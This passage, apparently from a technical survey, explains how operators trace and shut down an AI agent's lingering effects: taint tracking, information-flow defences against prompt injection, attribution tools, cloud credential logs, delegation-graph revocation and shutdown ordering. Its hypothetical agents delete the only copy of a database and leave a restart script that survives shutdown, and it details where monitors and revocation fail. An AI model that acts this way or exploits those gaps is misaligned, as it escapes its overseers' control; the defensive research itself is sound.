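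The slowdown matters much less when the operator tracks only one program for one pass. S took about a minute to get from F to L. A tracker that slowed S sixfold would give the operator an answer in about six minutes, and even Newsome and Song's prototype would take less than forty. Setting up the tracking will probably take longer than running it.

The operator can do this after the fact in two ways. The first uses libdft, which can attach to a program that is already running. The operator could attach it to S, have S reread F, and follow the setting through the next backup. This needs no recordings, but it slows the real service. It also shows what S does now, which may differ from what S did at 10:12 if the archive has changed.

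The alternative is to replay this morning's run on another machine. The company must already have recorded everything S took in, including files, network data and clock readings, as well as the order in which its threads ran. The replay doesn't slow the live service, and the operator can repeat it with different labels. A dissertation by Ming covers this kind of offline analysis, which separates the tracking from the program's run. Many processors can now record the path a program takes with little overhead, which supplies part of what a replay needs. Few companies will have the rest for a service like S unless somebody decided in advance to record it.

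The two-run comparison is a sensible first choice for a predictable program that the operator can safely copy. It uses the same recordings, runs at ordinary speed and catches implicit flow. Tracking is better when small timing differences make two runs hard to compare, or when the operator wants to know which of several files from P0 a line in L came from. A label in L is good evidence that the agent's data got there, but a missing label is much weaker evidence that it didn't. If a mistake would be serious, the operator should not leave a program running just because the label is missing.

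None of this will work on C when it reads N tomorrow. C's harness is an ordinary program, but the note will pass through a language model. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains that text passing through a model may come out reworded or may only influence which tool the agent uses next.

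## Tracing influence through the language model

Suppose N reads: "Reports database moved to V. The original on the old server can go." The next day, an employee asks C, the agent that shares this memory, to free some space on the old server. C loads N along with the request, lists the disk and makes three tool calls. It deletes the folder that holds the original database, compresses last year's logs, and emails the employee that it removed the leftover copy because the reports are now on a cloud machine. If the operator stopped P2 before it finished copying, C has deleted the only complete version of the reports.

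The operator wants to know which of the three calls P0's note caused. In this example, it caused the deletion and the email, but C would have compressed the logs anyway. The operator needs to ask this only about models other than P0's own, because everything P0 did is already on the operator's list, whatever prompted it. C, B and any other agent that read P0's output may have acted on it or ignored it.

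A language model is the hardest thing in the graph to trace through, because it computes each piece of its output from all the text in its context. Running C's model under a taint tracker would not help, because the tracker gives the result of a calculation the label of any labelled input, and so would label everything C wrote. Searching for N's wording would miss both the delete command, which contains a folder path that C found in the disk listing, and the email, which shares hardly any words with N.

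### Labels that never come off

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, start from the cautious rule. Their system, FIDES, attaches a label to every message in an agent's run. If the model receives messages $m_1, \dots, m_k$, its reply gets all their labels combined:

$$\lambda(\text{reply}) = \lambda(m_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \lambda(m_k).$$

A label can be "trusted" or "untrusted", or it can be the set of everyone who may have contributed, in which case $\sqcup$ is set union. If the request is labeled {employee} and N is labeled {P0}, all three of C's calls get the label {employee, P0}.

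FIDES is a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. It checks the labels before each tool call and refuses consequential calls that depend on untrusted text. Too many labels make it refuse too many calls. In a shutdown, they would put the compressed logs on the operator's list along with the deleted database.

Labels also accumulate, because C's conversation keeps every label it has received and passes them all to whatever C writes next. This is dependence explosion again, with a model in place of the long-running program. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this "label creep" in teams of 5 to 20 agents, without running any language models. Labels spread less when agents could send results to each other directly. In a 20-call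 task with four sensitive calls, routing everything through one coordinator labelled about 5 percentage points more of the calls than the best layout did. No layout stopped the spread, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

Costa and colleagues mention one way to do that, which Shoaib Siddiqui and others developed. The harness works out which messages influenced a reply, then generates the reply again from those alone. If the new reply is about as good, the harness uses it, and the new reply needs only the labels of the messages that went into it. This is safe because the model didn't have the other messages when it generated the new reply. But the harness has to do this while C is working, because regenerating the email next week won't change the one C sent.

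Tracing P0 also requires different labels than stopping an attacker does. Costa and colleagues assume that the company's own models and instructions are trustworthy, so a note that one company agent left for another could easily count as trusted, and a two-value label would then miss N. Labeling items with their set of contributors avoids this, as long as the memory store keeps N's label until C reads it. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that keeps labels on stored items from one request to the next.

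### Keeping the note out of the plan

FIDES limits the spread of labels by hiding data from the model. If a tool result would add a label to the conversation, FIDES stores the result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. If the task depends on the contents, the model can have a second, isolated model answer a question about them in a fixed format, such as yes or no. FIDES records the format in the label, so a company can allow decisions that rest on one bit of untrusted data and refuse those that rest on free text.

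An operator tracing P0 should keep the label on yes-or-no answers, because a yes to "Does the note permit deleting the original?" is all C needs to delete the database. Dropping the label from these answers is a reasonable exception for security, since an attacker can't do much with one bit.

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, separates the two models more strictly. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

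1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. An interpreter runs the program. Whenever the program needs something from outside material, a second model with no tools extracts it.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with who may read it, and checks the tags before each tool call.

Text in N can change a value in the program but can't add a step. Suppose C's plan is to list the disk, have the second model pick out unneeded folders, delete them, compress the old logs, and report back. Each deleted folder's name then has N among its sources, while the log files' names have only the disk listing. Because the planning model never received N, the tags correctly separate the deletion from the compression, which the cautious rule could not do.

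The drawback is that C has to plan without knowing what it will find. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 92 ordinary tasks with no attack. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an undefended agent completed 58% of them and CaMeL completed 38%. Newer models may plan better, but some tasks depend on what the agent reads along the way. CaMeL also treats the planning model as trustworthy, so if P0 had run under CaMeL, the tags on P0's own calls would not have included P0.

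Having the plan in advance is useful for another reason. Nikolaou and colleagues check a CaMeL plan against rules about its whole course before it runs, such as a rule that any ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed. A company could require the same of rented machines:

$$\text{always}\big(\text{rented}(x) \Rightarrow \text{eventually}(\text{released}(x))\big).$$

This would not have released V at 10:20, because the operator stopped P0 partway through. But the rest of the plan would have listed the cleanup that P0 never did.

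### Recording where each argument came from

A less intrusive approach is to leave the agent as it is and record the source of everything it passes to a tool. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, write a run as

$$\tau = (u, c_1, \dots, c_n), \qquad c_i = (t_i, A_i, r_i),$$

where $u$ is the user's request and $c_i$ is a tool call with tool $t_i$, arguments $A_i$ and result $r_i$. Each argument in $A_i$ has four parts $(a, v, s, d)$: a name, a value, a set of sources and a type of derivation. The sources come from $\{u, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}\}$, and the derivation is "verbatim", "derived" or "generated". The tool calls and their source pointers form a directed graph.

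In C's run, let $c_1$ load N, $c_2$ list the disk and $c_3$ delete the folder. The argument of $c_3$ is a path that C copied from the listing, so its source is $c_2$ and its derivation is "verbatim". The graph therefore has an edge from $c_2$ to $c_3$ but none from $c_1$. It correctly shows where the path came from, but not why C deleted the folder.

The agent also reports the sources itself, because Agent-Sentry adds instructions to do so with each call. Sequeira and colleagues don't fully trust these reports, so their software also searches untrusted tool results for the value. This catches an agent that says the user supplied a value it actually copied from an email, but not if the agent reworded the value. That limitation matters more if the agent under investigation reports the sources, as P0 would.

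Agent-Sentry uses the graph to learn what an agent's legitimate runs look like and blocks calls that don't fit. On 5,380 recorded runs, it allowed 96.4% of the legitimate ones and blocked 96.8% of the successful attacks. These are good results for blocking, but they don't measure how often the reported sources were right, which an operator would need to know.

### Running a decision again

To find out why C deleted the folder, the operator could run the decision again with N changed. He and colleagues built AttriGuard on this idea, though it rewords outside material instead of removing it. Before each tool call, it does the following:

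1. It takes the call that the agent proposes.
2. A second model rewrites everything the agent's tools have returned, turning structured data into plain sentences and commands into descriptions of commands.
3. The agent's model receives the same request and the same past actions, but with the rewritten results, and proposes a call again.
4. If an equivalent call appears, AttriGuard carries out the original. Otherwise, it blocks it.

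Ideally, this would measure the control effect of the outside material on call $c$,

$$CE(c) = \log p(c) - \log p_0(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability of the call with the original text and $p_0(c)$ its probability once the text can inform the agent but no longer steer it. If rewording cuts the probability from 0.9 to 0.03, the effect is $\ln 30$, or about 3.4. Companies that sell access to models generally don't reveal these probabilities for whole tool calls, so AttriGuard only checks whether the call survives.

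No attack with fixed wording succeeded against AttriGuard in the main benchmark. Attackers who could adapt their wording over 200 attempts succeeded in 6.6% of cases with one model and 9.8% with another. But AttriGuard would probably let C's deletion through, because it would reword N as something like "The note states that the original can go", which still gives C the fact it acted on. This is by design, since an agent is supposed to use facts from what it reads. An operator tracing P0 has to count facts as well as commands as influence, so the rerun needs a neutral text in place of N.

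### Following the note through memory

NeuroTaint, built by Cai and colleagues, comes closest to what the operator needs because it works from logs after the run and looks for influence of any kind. It still needs one list of tools whose results might be tainted and another of tools whose calls matter. The operator could put memory reads on the first list and file deletion on the second.

For each call that matters, NeuroTaint first compares the source with the call's arguments. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the source, then for shared sequences of characters, and then for similar meaning. To compare meaning, a small model turns each text into a list of numbers, $e(x)$, and NeuroTaint computes

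$$\text{similarity}(x, y) = \frac{e(x) \cdot e(y)}{\lVert e(x) \rVert\, \lVert e(y) \rVert}.$$

A score of at least 0.60 normally counts as a match. The method also compares chunks of the source separately, in case the comparison with a long page misses one relevant sentence. This could well link N to C's email.

If nothing matches, as with the deletion, NeuroTaint runs a removal test. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as a message that the search found nothing, and has a judge model predict whether the agent would still have made the call. The prompt that Cai and colleagues print doesn't rerun the agent, so the result is one model's prediction of what another would do. This uses only 457 tokens on average, but it is weaker evidence than a rerun.

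The last part is lineage. When an agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels with it and restores them when a later session loads it. For this to work on N, the company must have installed NeuroTaint before P0 wrote N. Even then, N's influence can continue after N is deleted. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that the same content becomes more dangerous as an agent turns it from a passing remark into a memory, and then into a rule. After tomorrow's task, for example, C might save a procedure for freeing space that includes deleting old report folders, and deleting N would not remove that procedure.

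### How well it worked

No existing benchmark labelled whether a source influenced an action, so Cai and colleagues made one. It has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 software frameworks for building agents. The source influences the action in half of the scenarios. Two of the researchers reviewed all the scenario templates and finalized the labels before comparing the tools. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini five times per scenario, and the majority outcome counted as the result.

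NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921, meaning that 92.1% of what it flagged was real influence, and a recall of 0.935, meaning that it found 93.5% of the real cases. F1, which combines the two, was 0.928. For FIDES it was 0.522. The results varied a lot by type of case:

| Type of case | Cases | NeuroTaint correct | FIDES correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence: exact or nearly exact copying | 60 | 60 | 45 |
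| Influence: repeated rewording | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Influence: on the decision, with no copying | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Influence: across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Influence: other | 28 | 27 | 10 |
| No influence, but the same topic | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| No influence: other | 186 | 184 | 89 |

The comparison with FIDES doesn't mean much. A tool that flagged all 400 scenarios would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, so FIDES did worse than flagging everything. But FIDES was built to stop risky calls, and it was tested here on a different task, using a benchmark that the competing tool's makers designed around the flows their tool looks for.

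NeuroTaint's own results are more informative, but they would be worse in a shutdown for two reasons. The first is that influence would be much rarer than in the test, where it was present in half of the cases. Suppose other agents make 1,000 tool calls in the week after the stop, and P0's notes influence 10 of them. At the test's rates, NeuroTaint would find 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag 8% of the other 990, or about 79. Its precision would fall from 92% to about 10%.

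The other problem is that NeuroTaint got all 14 cases wrong in which the action was about the same subject as the source but did not come from it. Agents that share a memory usually work on the same things, so nearly everything C does with the reports will resemble N. Fourteen cases is a small sample, but a score of zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

### A chain of ten steps

P0's influence may also pass through several agents. C could put the new location of the reports in a summary, a second agent could plan from the summary, and a third could carry out the plan. If NeuroTaint finds each step with probability 0.935 and its errors are independent, the probability that it finds all ten steps of a chain is

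$$0.935^{10} \approx 0.51.$$

The errors may well not be independent. If each step has a recall of 0.935, the chance of finding all ten ranges from 0.35, if each step is missed in a different 6.5% of chains, to 0.935, if the misses all fall in the same chains. Such clustering seems plausible because NeuroTaint missed no cases of direct copying and most of its misses involved rewording.

Recall may also drop along the chain, because each rewording leaves less of N to match. Matching the tenth text with N is harder than matching it with the ninth. With repeated rewording, NeuroTaint found 35 of 42 cases, or 83%. If that were the recall for each step, the chance of tracing all ten steps would be 0.16. Recall for a single step is probably higher, though, because each of those cases already includes several rewordings. Nobody seems to have measured recall over a complete chain. Wang and colleagues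 catalogued benchmarks for agent traces and found none that tests this.

An operator can avoid some of this by keeping the lineage even where the text is no longer similar. If the logs show that each agent loaded the previous one's text, there is a path to the tenth action, and it stays on the list as a candidate. The operator can then use NeuroTaint's score to help decide what to check first.

### What a rerun can establish

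A real rerun with N removed is better evidence than a judge's opinion, but it is less reliable when sampling is random, when the surroundings have changed, or when another cause could produce the same effect as N.

Models choose their output partly at random, so C might not delete the folder a second time even with N in place. He et al. used settings meant to remove the randomness and still saw results vary, which they attribute mainly to providers sending requests to differently configured machines. Sequeira et al. tested Agent-Sentry on stored runs because fresh runs would have differed each time. Formal guarantees also have to allow for randomness, so *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which defines a small programming language for agents, offers only a probabilistic version of noninterference.

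The operator therefore has to run C many times with N and many times without it. Suppose C deletes the folder in 18 of 20 runs with N and in 6 of 20 without, so that $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.3$. If N never makes a deletion less likely, the probability that the actual deletion needed N is

$$\frac{p - q}{p} = \frac{0.9 - 0.3}{0.9} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Twenty runs of each kind are enough to see a difference this large. If N raised the chance of deletion from 1% to 5%, the operator would need several hundred. The result is still a probability, but the operator has to make a yes-or-no decision about undoing the deletion.

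*GIF* (2026) measures how strongly one part of the input influences the output without removing that part. It slightly changes the numbers that represent the part and records how much the probabilities of the possible outputs shift. This requires access to the model's internals, which ordinary customers of a closed model don't have.

The folder is now gone, so C would see a different disk listing in a rerun, and the operator has to give it the recorded one. If C then takes a step it didn't take the first time, the operator has no recorded result to give it. AttriGuard avoids this by holding all past actions fixed and testing only the next one. Even so, its second run sometimes diverged from the first. On travel tasks with up to 18 tool calls, Llama 3.3 70B completed about 20% fewer tasks because AttriGuard misclassified ordinary variation as an attack.

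Holding the past fixed also hides indirect influence. Suppose N led C to check V, and C wrote in its notes, "New copy confirmed, old one redundant." If the operator removes N but leaves C's notes in the history, C will delete the folder again and N will seem to have had no influence. NeuroTaint's removal test has the same weakness, since its two versions of the history are identical except for the source. The operator should start the rerun before C first read N, or remove everything in the history that came from N.

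Two sources can be interchangeable causes, like P0 and the company's configuration tool, which would have added the nightly task T if P0 hadn't. Suppose a page on the company's internal website says, as N does, that the old database can be deleted. C would still delete the folder if either N or the page were removed, so removing one source at a time, as NeuroTaint does, would wrongly suggest that neither influenced C. Testing every combination of sources quickly becomes impractical, because 20 sources have more than a million combinations.

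For a shutdown, though, most of those combinations don't matter. The operator wants to know what C would have done without P0, so the only comparison needed is with a run that leaves out everything that came from P0. If P0 also wrote the web page, the page is removed along with N, but if an employee wrote it independently, it stays. If the deletion still happens, it did not depend on P0. The operator needs good lineage records to know what to remove, so they are more useful than a cleverer removal test.

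### Influence through training

Agents' work can also influence a model through training. Suppose the company fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on 50,000 transcripts of its agents' runs, including 40 of P0's. The training logs can show exactly which transcripts were used, but not how P0's 40 changed the model, because training adjusts the same weights in response to every transcript. Deleting the 40 files after training doesn't change the weights.

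The direct way to test whether the 40 transcripts influenced the model is to train it again without them and compare the results. Training is partly random, so the operator would need several models trained with the transcripts and several trained without them to tell the transcripts' effect from chance. That is feasible for a short fine-tuning run but not for the original training of a large model.

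Statisticians have a shortcut called influence functions, which estimates the effect of leaving out one example without retraining. Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained weights, $n$ the number of examples, $L(z, \hat\theta)$ the model's error on example $z$, and $f(\hat\theta)$ a measure of the behaviour in question, such as how readily the model deletes old folders. Then leaving out $z$ changes the behaviour by about

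$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta),$$

where $H$ describes how the average error curves around $\hat\theta$. In plain terms, an example matters if learning from it pushed the weights in a direction that affects the behaviour. But $H$ has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with a billion weights would need $10^{18}$ entries, and in practice people have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training settled at a minimum and that leaving out the example makes only a small difference. Neither is certain for a language model, and the estimate gets shakier when many related transcripts go at once.

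Even a good estimate covers only the behaviour someone thought to measure. Chen and colleagues note that recovery has to address every place where the influence could reappear, whereas one successful path is enough to prove an attack. They found little research on repairing what was derived from a bad update, or on checking whether the problem returns once the agent resumes learning.

Restoring an earlier version of the model is easier than measuring how the transcripts influenced it. If the company kept the model from before the fine-tuning, it can return to that version and train again without P0's transcripts. Deciding what else to leave out is harder. C's transcript from the next day isn't one of the 40, but it contains a deletion that C made because of N, and a model trained on it could learn to do the same.

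## Following credentials and delegated work across organisations

On the company's server, one kernel records both ends of every link, but its records stop at the network, so they don't cover V and B. To follow either, the operator needs something that appears in both organisations' records, such as a request identifier, the name of a key, or a record of who gave permission to whom.

### Identifiers that travel with a request

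Large websites have a similar problem, because one click can set off requests among dozens of services. Engineers deal with it through distributed tracing, in which each service passes an identifier on to the next. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) sets a common format. It adds a line called traceparent to each web request, with two main parts:

- a trace-id of 32 hexadecimal digits, which stays the same along the whole chain;
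- a parent-id of 16 digits, which identifies one request and changes at each step.

Suppose B passes some of P0's work to H, a helper agent at B's company. If B copies the trace-id into its request to H, anyone with all the logs can search for that trace-id and find the path from P0 to B to H. The parent-ids show which request led to which.

The path breaks if any service fails to pass on the identifier. Dapr, a toolkit for building such services, creates a new trace-id when a request arrives without one, according to its *W3C trace context overview*. H's records would then look complete but carry a different trace-id, so a search for the original would end at B with no sign that anything was missing.

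Sampling causes the same problem. Many services record only some requests to save money, and W3C warns that this leaves broken traces. If P0's company, B and H each kept a random 1 request in 100, all three would record the same request only once in a million. The caller can set a flag in traceparent to show later services that it may have recorded the request, but they are free to ignore the flag. A company that wants to trace its agents should therefore record every request that creates something or hands over work.

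Agents commonly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Model Context Protocol (2026) lists changes for July, including a convention for carrying traceparent in MCP requests. The same revision removed sessions, which makes the trace-id more valuable because a tool's log no longer has a session number that groups P0's calls. Clients should also name themselves on each request, but P0 could give any name.

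### Finding V and K in the cloud log

A cloud provider's audit log usually shows which credential made each request. In CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon's cloud service, an entry can include the account, the key that signed the request and, for a temporary credential, how the caller obtained it, as AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* explains. With a log like this, the operator can trace forwards through keys:

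1. Search for requests from the employee's account while P0 was running. This finds the creation of V at 10:08 and of K at 10:09.
2. Search for later requests signed with K.
3. Repeat the search for any key or machine that those requests created.

The second step can fail because AWS sometimes leaves the key field blank for security reasons. The third step matters because a program on V could have used K to create a second key, which would still work after the operator disabled K.

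The first step works well only if nobody else was using the employee's account. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* points out that logs often record an agent's request as if the user had made it. If the employee had six agents running on one account, the log would mix their requests with the employee's own. The operator could narrow them down by time and network address, but disabling the account would stop the other five agents and lock out the employee.

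An administrator can prevent this in advance. On AWS, a program can take on a role, which is a set of permissions it holds for a limited time. Administrators can require a session name, which distinguishes agents that use the same role, and a "source identity", such as "P0". According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, the source identity stays attached when a program uses one role to take on another, and nobody can change it once it is set. If P0 had used its role to take on a second one, the log would still show "P0".

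Some of B's work may also appear here. When an outside supplier uses temporary delegated access to a customer's account, AWS adds the supplier's account number to each entry. This would distinguish the work of B's company from the employee's, but not B's work from that of other agents at the company.

Ownership tags are a useful backup. A tag is a label on a resource, such as "created by P0", so it can still link V to P0 after the company has deleted the log. But P0 could leave the tag off unless the account refuses to create untagged machines, and a copy of V's disk might not inherit it. Keys need named owners too. *AI Identity (2026)* cites an industry group's argument that every identity issued to software should have a named owner and an entry in an authoritative registry. With such an entry for K, the operator would not have to search the log to find out who created K.

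### Finding the task at B

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard way for one agent to ask another to do work. It reached version 1.0 in March 2026. When P0 sends B a request, B's server can create a task and give it an identifier. If P0's log contains the identifier, the operator can ask B's server to report on the task or cancel it.

If the task identifier is lost, the operator can request a list of running tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that version 1.0 added this function, and that before then a client that lost its task identifiers also lost the work. The list includes only tasks the caller has permission to see, so the operator should fetch it before disabling the credential that P0 used with B.

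H will not be on that list. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) explains that each onward step is a new A2A request, so H can identify B as its caller but not P0. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a message can refer to related tasks but has no field for the chain of agents behind a request. The operation a message asks for may appear only in free text.

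| Item | What links it to P0 | How the link can fail |
|---|---|---|
| V | the log entry for its creation, or an ownership tag | several agents share the account, or nobody added a tag |
| K | the log entry for its creation, then each request signed with it | the log leaves out the key |
| the task at B | the task identifier, or B's list of running tasks | the operator no longer has permission to read the list |
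| H | a trace-id that B passed on | B drops it, or one of the services records only a sample |

### The delegation graph

These records show what P0 asked for, but not always whether B still has permission to do it. To check that, the operator needs a delegation graph. Its nodes are people, organisations and agents, and its edges show who gave which permission or task to whom. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) keeps this graph separate from the provenance graph.

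The credential itself can store the chain. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, gives an example. Following this example, B's credential would name the employee as the source of the authority, B as the agent now acting and P0 as the agent before it. It would also contain the task identifier, the permitted actions and an expiry time. AGNTCY does not issue such credentials yet.

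The reliability of a delegation chain depends on the keys that protect it. Donno and colleagues built a mock insurance claim that passed from a client through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. Their checks rejected 14 of 15 attacks. The remaining attack added a permission to approve payment, and it passed a test of the path check because that check covered only which agents were in the chain and their order. In a separate experiment, the hospital's agent, which held the shared key protecting the record of permissions, raised the payment limit from €120 to €9,000, and the insurer's agent accepted the result. An operator could therefore know which agents were in the chain but have the wrong list of permissions. It would be safer for each party to sign what it delegates with a key that nobody else holds.

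### Withdrawing one delegation

In the running example, B has two sources of authority:

$$\text{company} \to \text{P0} \to \text{B} \to \text{H}, \qquad \text{second client} \to \text{B}.$$

Let $G$ be this graph and $e$ the edge from P0 to B. The company and the second client are the roots, where authority begins, and $\text{reach}(G)$ is everything that can be reached from a root. *VERA* defines the agents that lose authority when someone withdraws $e$ as

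$$\text{lost}(e) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\}).$$

These are the agents reachable in the full graph but not in the graph without $e$. There are none here, because B is still reachable from the second client, and H is reachable through B. A simpler rule that cancels B and everything below it would stop both agents and ruin the second client's work.

If the second client had already left, every path to B and H would go through $e$, and both should lose their authority. A company that cancels only what it finds in its own records would miss H, which appears only in the records of B's company.

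In the first case, B loses nothing, even though it should no longer touch the company's reports. Drawing a separate graph for each permission fixes this, and is possible because VERA's signed records specify what each delegation allows. The second client never gave B permission to read the company's reports, so in the graph for that permission, the only path to B goes through $e$, and B and H both lose it. They keep their permission to handle the second client's files. This makes precise the earlier conclusion that B should be neither stopped entirely nor left alone.

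An operator who withdraws several delegations at once has to remove them all before working out who loses authority. If both clients withdraw their delegations to B and the software checks each withdrawal against the full graph, it will find the other client's delegation each time and leave B running. In a test on 39,991 sets of withdrawals in randomly generated graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets. The researchers chose sets aimed at agents with several sources of authority, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen in practice. But the error can occur when an operator shuts down an agent, because that often means withdrawing everything the agent delegated.

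### How VERA performed

The main test used LangGraph, a framework for building systems of agents. The researchers ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, which produced 500 runs and 2,000 signed delegations. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. In 8, organisations shared an agent. They then simulated 1,960 withdrawals of a single delegation:

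| Rule | Exactly right | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| VERA's rule | 100% | none |
| cancel everything below the withdrawn delegation | 35.7% | stopped the shared agent in all 320 cases where it had another source of authority |
| cancel only within one organisation | 49.0% | fell short in all 880 cases that crossed into another organisation |

VERA's perfect score means little, because the researchers used its rule to define the right answer. The test is more useful for showing how often the simpler rules go wrong, though the researchers also designed the workflows. They found some outside support in 28 LangGraph applications written by other people. In the 18 graphs without loops, which came from the applications' code rather than real runs, cancelling everything below a delegation would have given the wrong result for 54.9% of the edges.

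The calculation takes only about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents, but getting the graph is harder. VERA requires B's company to sign a list of every delegation that B has accepted, so that nobody can make B look disconnected by leaving out the second client. In the LangGraph runs, the software rejected all 260 attempts to leave out a delegation. But the second client may not want P0's company to know about it, and the evidence needed to check a withdrawal still came to about two-thirds of the full signed graph.

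VERA also assumes that one surviving source of authority is enough to keep a permission valid. If B needed both clients' approval for a job, losing either should end its permission, and the formula would have to change. The rule determines who should lose authority but doesn't cover how they find out.

### Authority is not causation

Suppose both clients share a storage area and have each given B permission to delete old files there, and P0 has asked B to do so tonight. If the operator then withdraws P0's delegation, B still has the second client's permission. A check against the delegation graph alone would therefore let the deletion go ahead, even though B is doing it because P0 asked. A provenance graph that includes B's queue would show that the instruction came from P0.

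Conversely, work can depend on a key that P0 created even though P0 neither started the work nor influenced its content. For example, a colleague might find K in a shared folder and use it for an unrelated report. Disabling K would stop the colleague's work regardless of what that work does.

| | Permission depends on P0 | Permission comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **P0 started or requested it** | B copying the company's reports | B's deletion tonight; T, if it runs under the database team's account |
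| **P0 did neither** | the colleague's report | B's own work for the second client |

The provenance graph can help with the rows, and the delegation graph with the columns. Both lead to the same decision for B's copying and for its work for the second client. A person has to decide the other two boxes, because withdrawing P0's authority would stop the colleague's harmless report but leave the deletion and T in place. Surapani and colleagues propose checking both graphs before each tool call, to see what authority is available and whether the content behind the request is allowed to use it. That check could have caught the deletion if B kept a record of where the request came from.

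### Giving agents identities and removing them

Much of this would be easier if P0 had its own identity instead of borrowing the employee's. Neither main protocol guarantees that today. Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes authorisation optional, and *AIP* (2026) reports a scan of about 2,000 MCP servers that found none with authentication. The July revision added no new authorisation model, according to *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), but it clarified how clients can request refresh tokens, which let them obtain new access tokens during long tasks. If an operator revokes only P0's current access token, a program with the refresh token may therefore get another.

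A2A lets an agent pause a task to ask for permission, and agents can pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person. But according to AGNTCY, the standard deliberately does not specify what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. Those details are up to whoever builds the agent or issues the credential.

Several proposals would fill the gap. AGNTCY gives each agent an identifier and a signed badge that another company can check without a prior relationship. *AIP* puts the delegation chain in a token that grows by 340 to 380 bytes with each delegation, and it rejected all 600 attacks in its tests. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems (2026)* deals with companies that share no public log and have not agreed on the graph beforehand, as is the case for P0's company and B's. *Agent Authenticator (2026)* ties each identity to a key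 held in hardware and lets an agent pass on only a subset of its own permissions. It also revokes an agent's credential if the chain of records of its actions breaks, so an agent that stops keeping records loses access.

For removal, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes a sequence modelled on what happens when an employee leaves:

1. The company deletes P0's identity from its central identity system, which cancels the credentials tied to it.
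2. That system notifies every connected organisation, using a protocol such as the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework.
3. Each organisation removes P0 from its lists of who may use what.
4. Someone transfers or shuts down the resources that P0 owned.

In the running example, this would cancel K only if the company had registered K as belonging to P0. If K belongs to the employee's account, it would remain valid. V has the same problem at the last step. The company should also keep a record of the retired identifier. Otherwise, log entries that mention it will be useless to a later investigator.

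Some tokens are harder to cancel because their holder can make a more restricted copy and pass it on without contacting the issuer. The issuer then doesn't know whom to notify. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved and suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows. With such a limit, B could still act after P0's removal, but only a set number of times. Even an organisation that receives the notice may not have acted on it, as the title of *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt (2026)* points out. That paper cites separate draft standards for agent certificates, agent identities, delegation receipts and token revocation, so companies that want to work together still have to agree on which to use.

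In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering every agent to a legally responsible person or organisation. They also believe that staff at most organisations already use agents without approval. Such an agent has no identity to delete, so an operator who wants to shut it down has to start from the employee's account and the cloud log.

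## Turning the trace into a list of things to stop

The operator at 10:20 stopped P0 first and then looked for the rest. That order leaves P2 free to start more processes while the operator reads logs, and stopping P0 may itself trigger something else. Lu instead proposes a coordinated shutdown, in which a controller that the agents can't alter works from records of everything they started or delegated. This is a design, and Lu gives no test results for it. The steps below follow Lu's design, with some additions.

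### The order of the steps

1. Stop the issue of new authority.
2. Disarm anything that starts when the agent falls silent.
3. Suspend the agent and whatever the trace has found so far.
4. Trace again, suspend anything new, and repeat until a pass finds nothing.
5. Decide what to do with each item.
6. Have someone else check the result.

The first step is for an administrator to block the employee's account from creating keys, machines and schedule entries, because otherwise the list can grow faster than the operator works through it. Existing credentials should keep working a little longer. The operator needs P0's credential for B to read B's list of running tasks, and cutting off all of P0's access at once could interrupt a signal that another program is waiting for.

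Suppose P0 had left a script that normally receives a signal from P0 every minute and starts the migration again after two minutes without one. The stop at 10:20 would then have caused a second migration at 10:22. Suspending P0 would have done the same, because a suspended agent sends nothing. Such a script needn't be malicious, since companies use the same method to restart services that crash. A forward trace finds the script because P0 created it, but somebody has to read the script to learn what triggers it. If the agent keeps a necessary service going, Lu proposes having a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops.

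Because all of this takes time, an operator who sees P0 deleting customer records should stop it at once and deal with the side effects later.

Suspending a process is better than killing it because the operator can undo a suspension. A suspended process keeps its memory, so if P2 was halfway through copying the only good version of the reports, it can be resumed and finish. But it also keeps any locks it holds on the database, and its network connections may time out, so suspension is suitable for minutes or hours rather than days.

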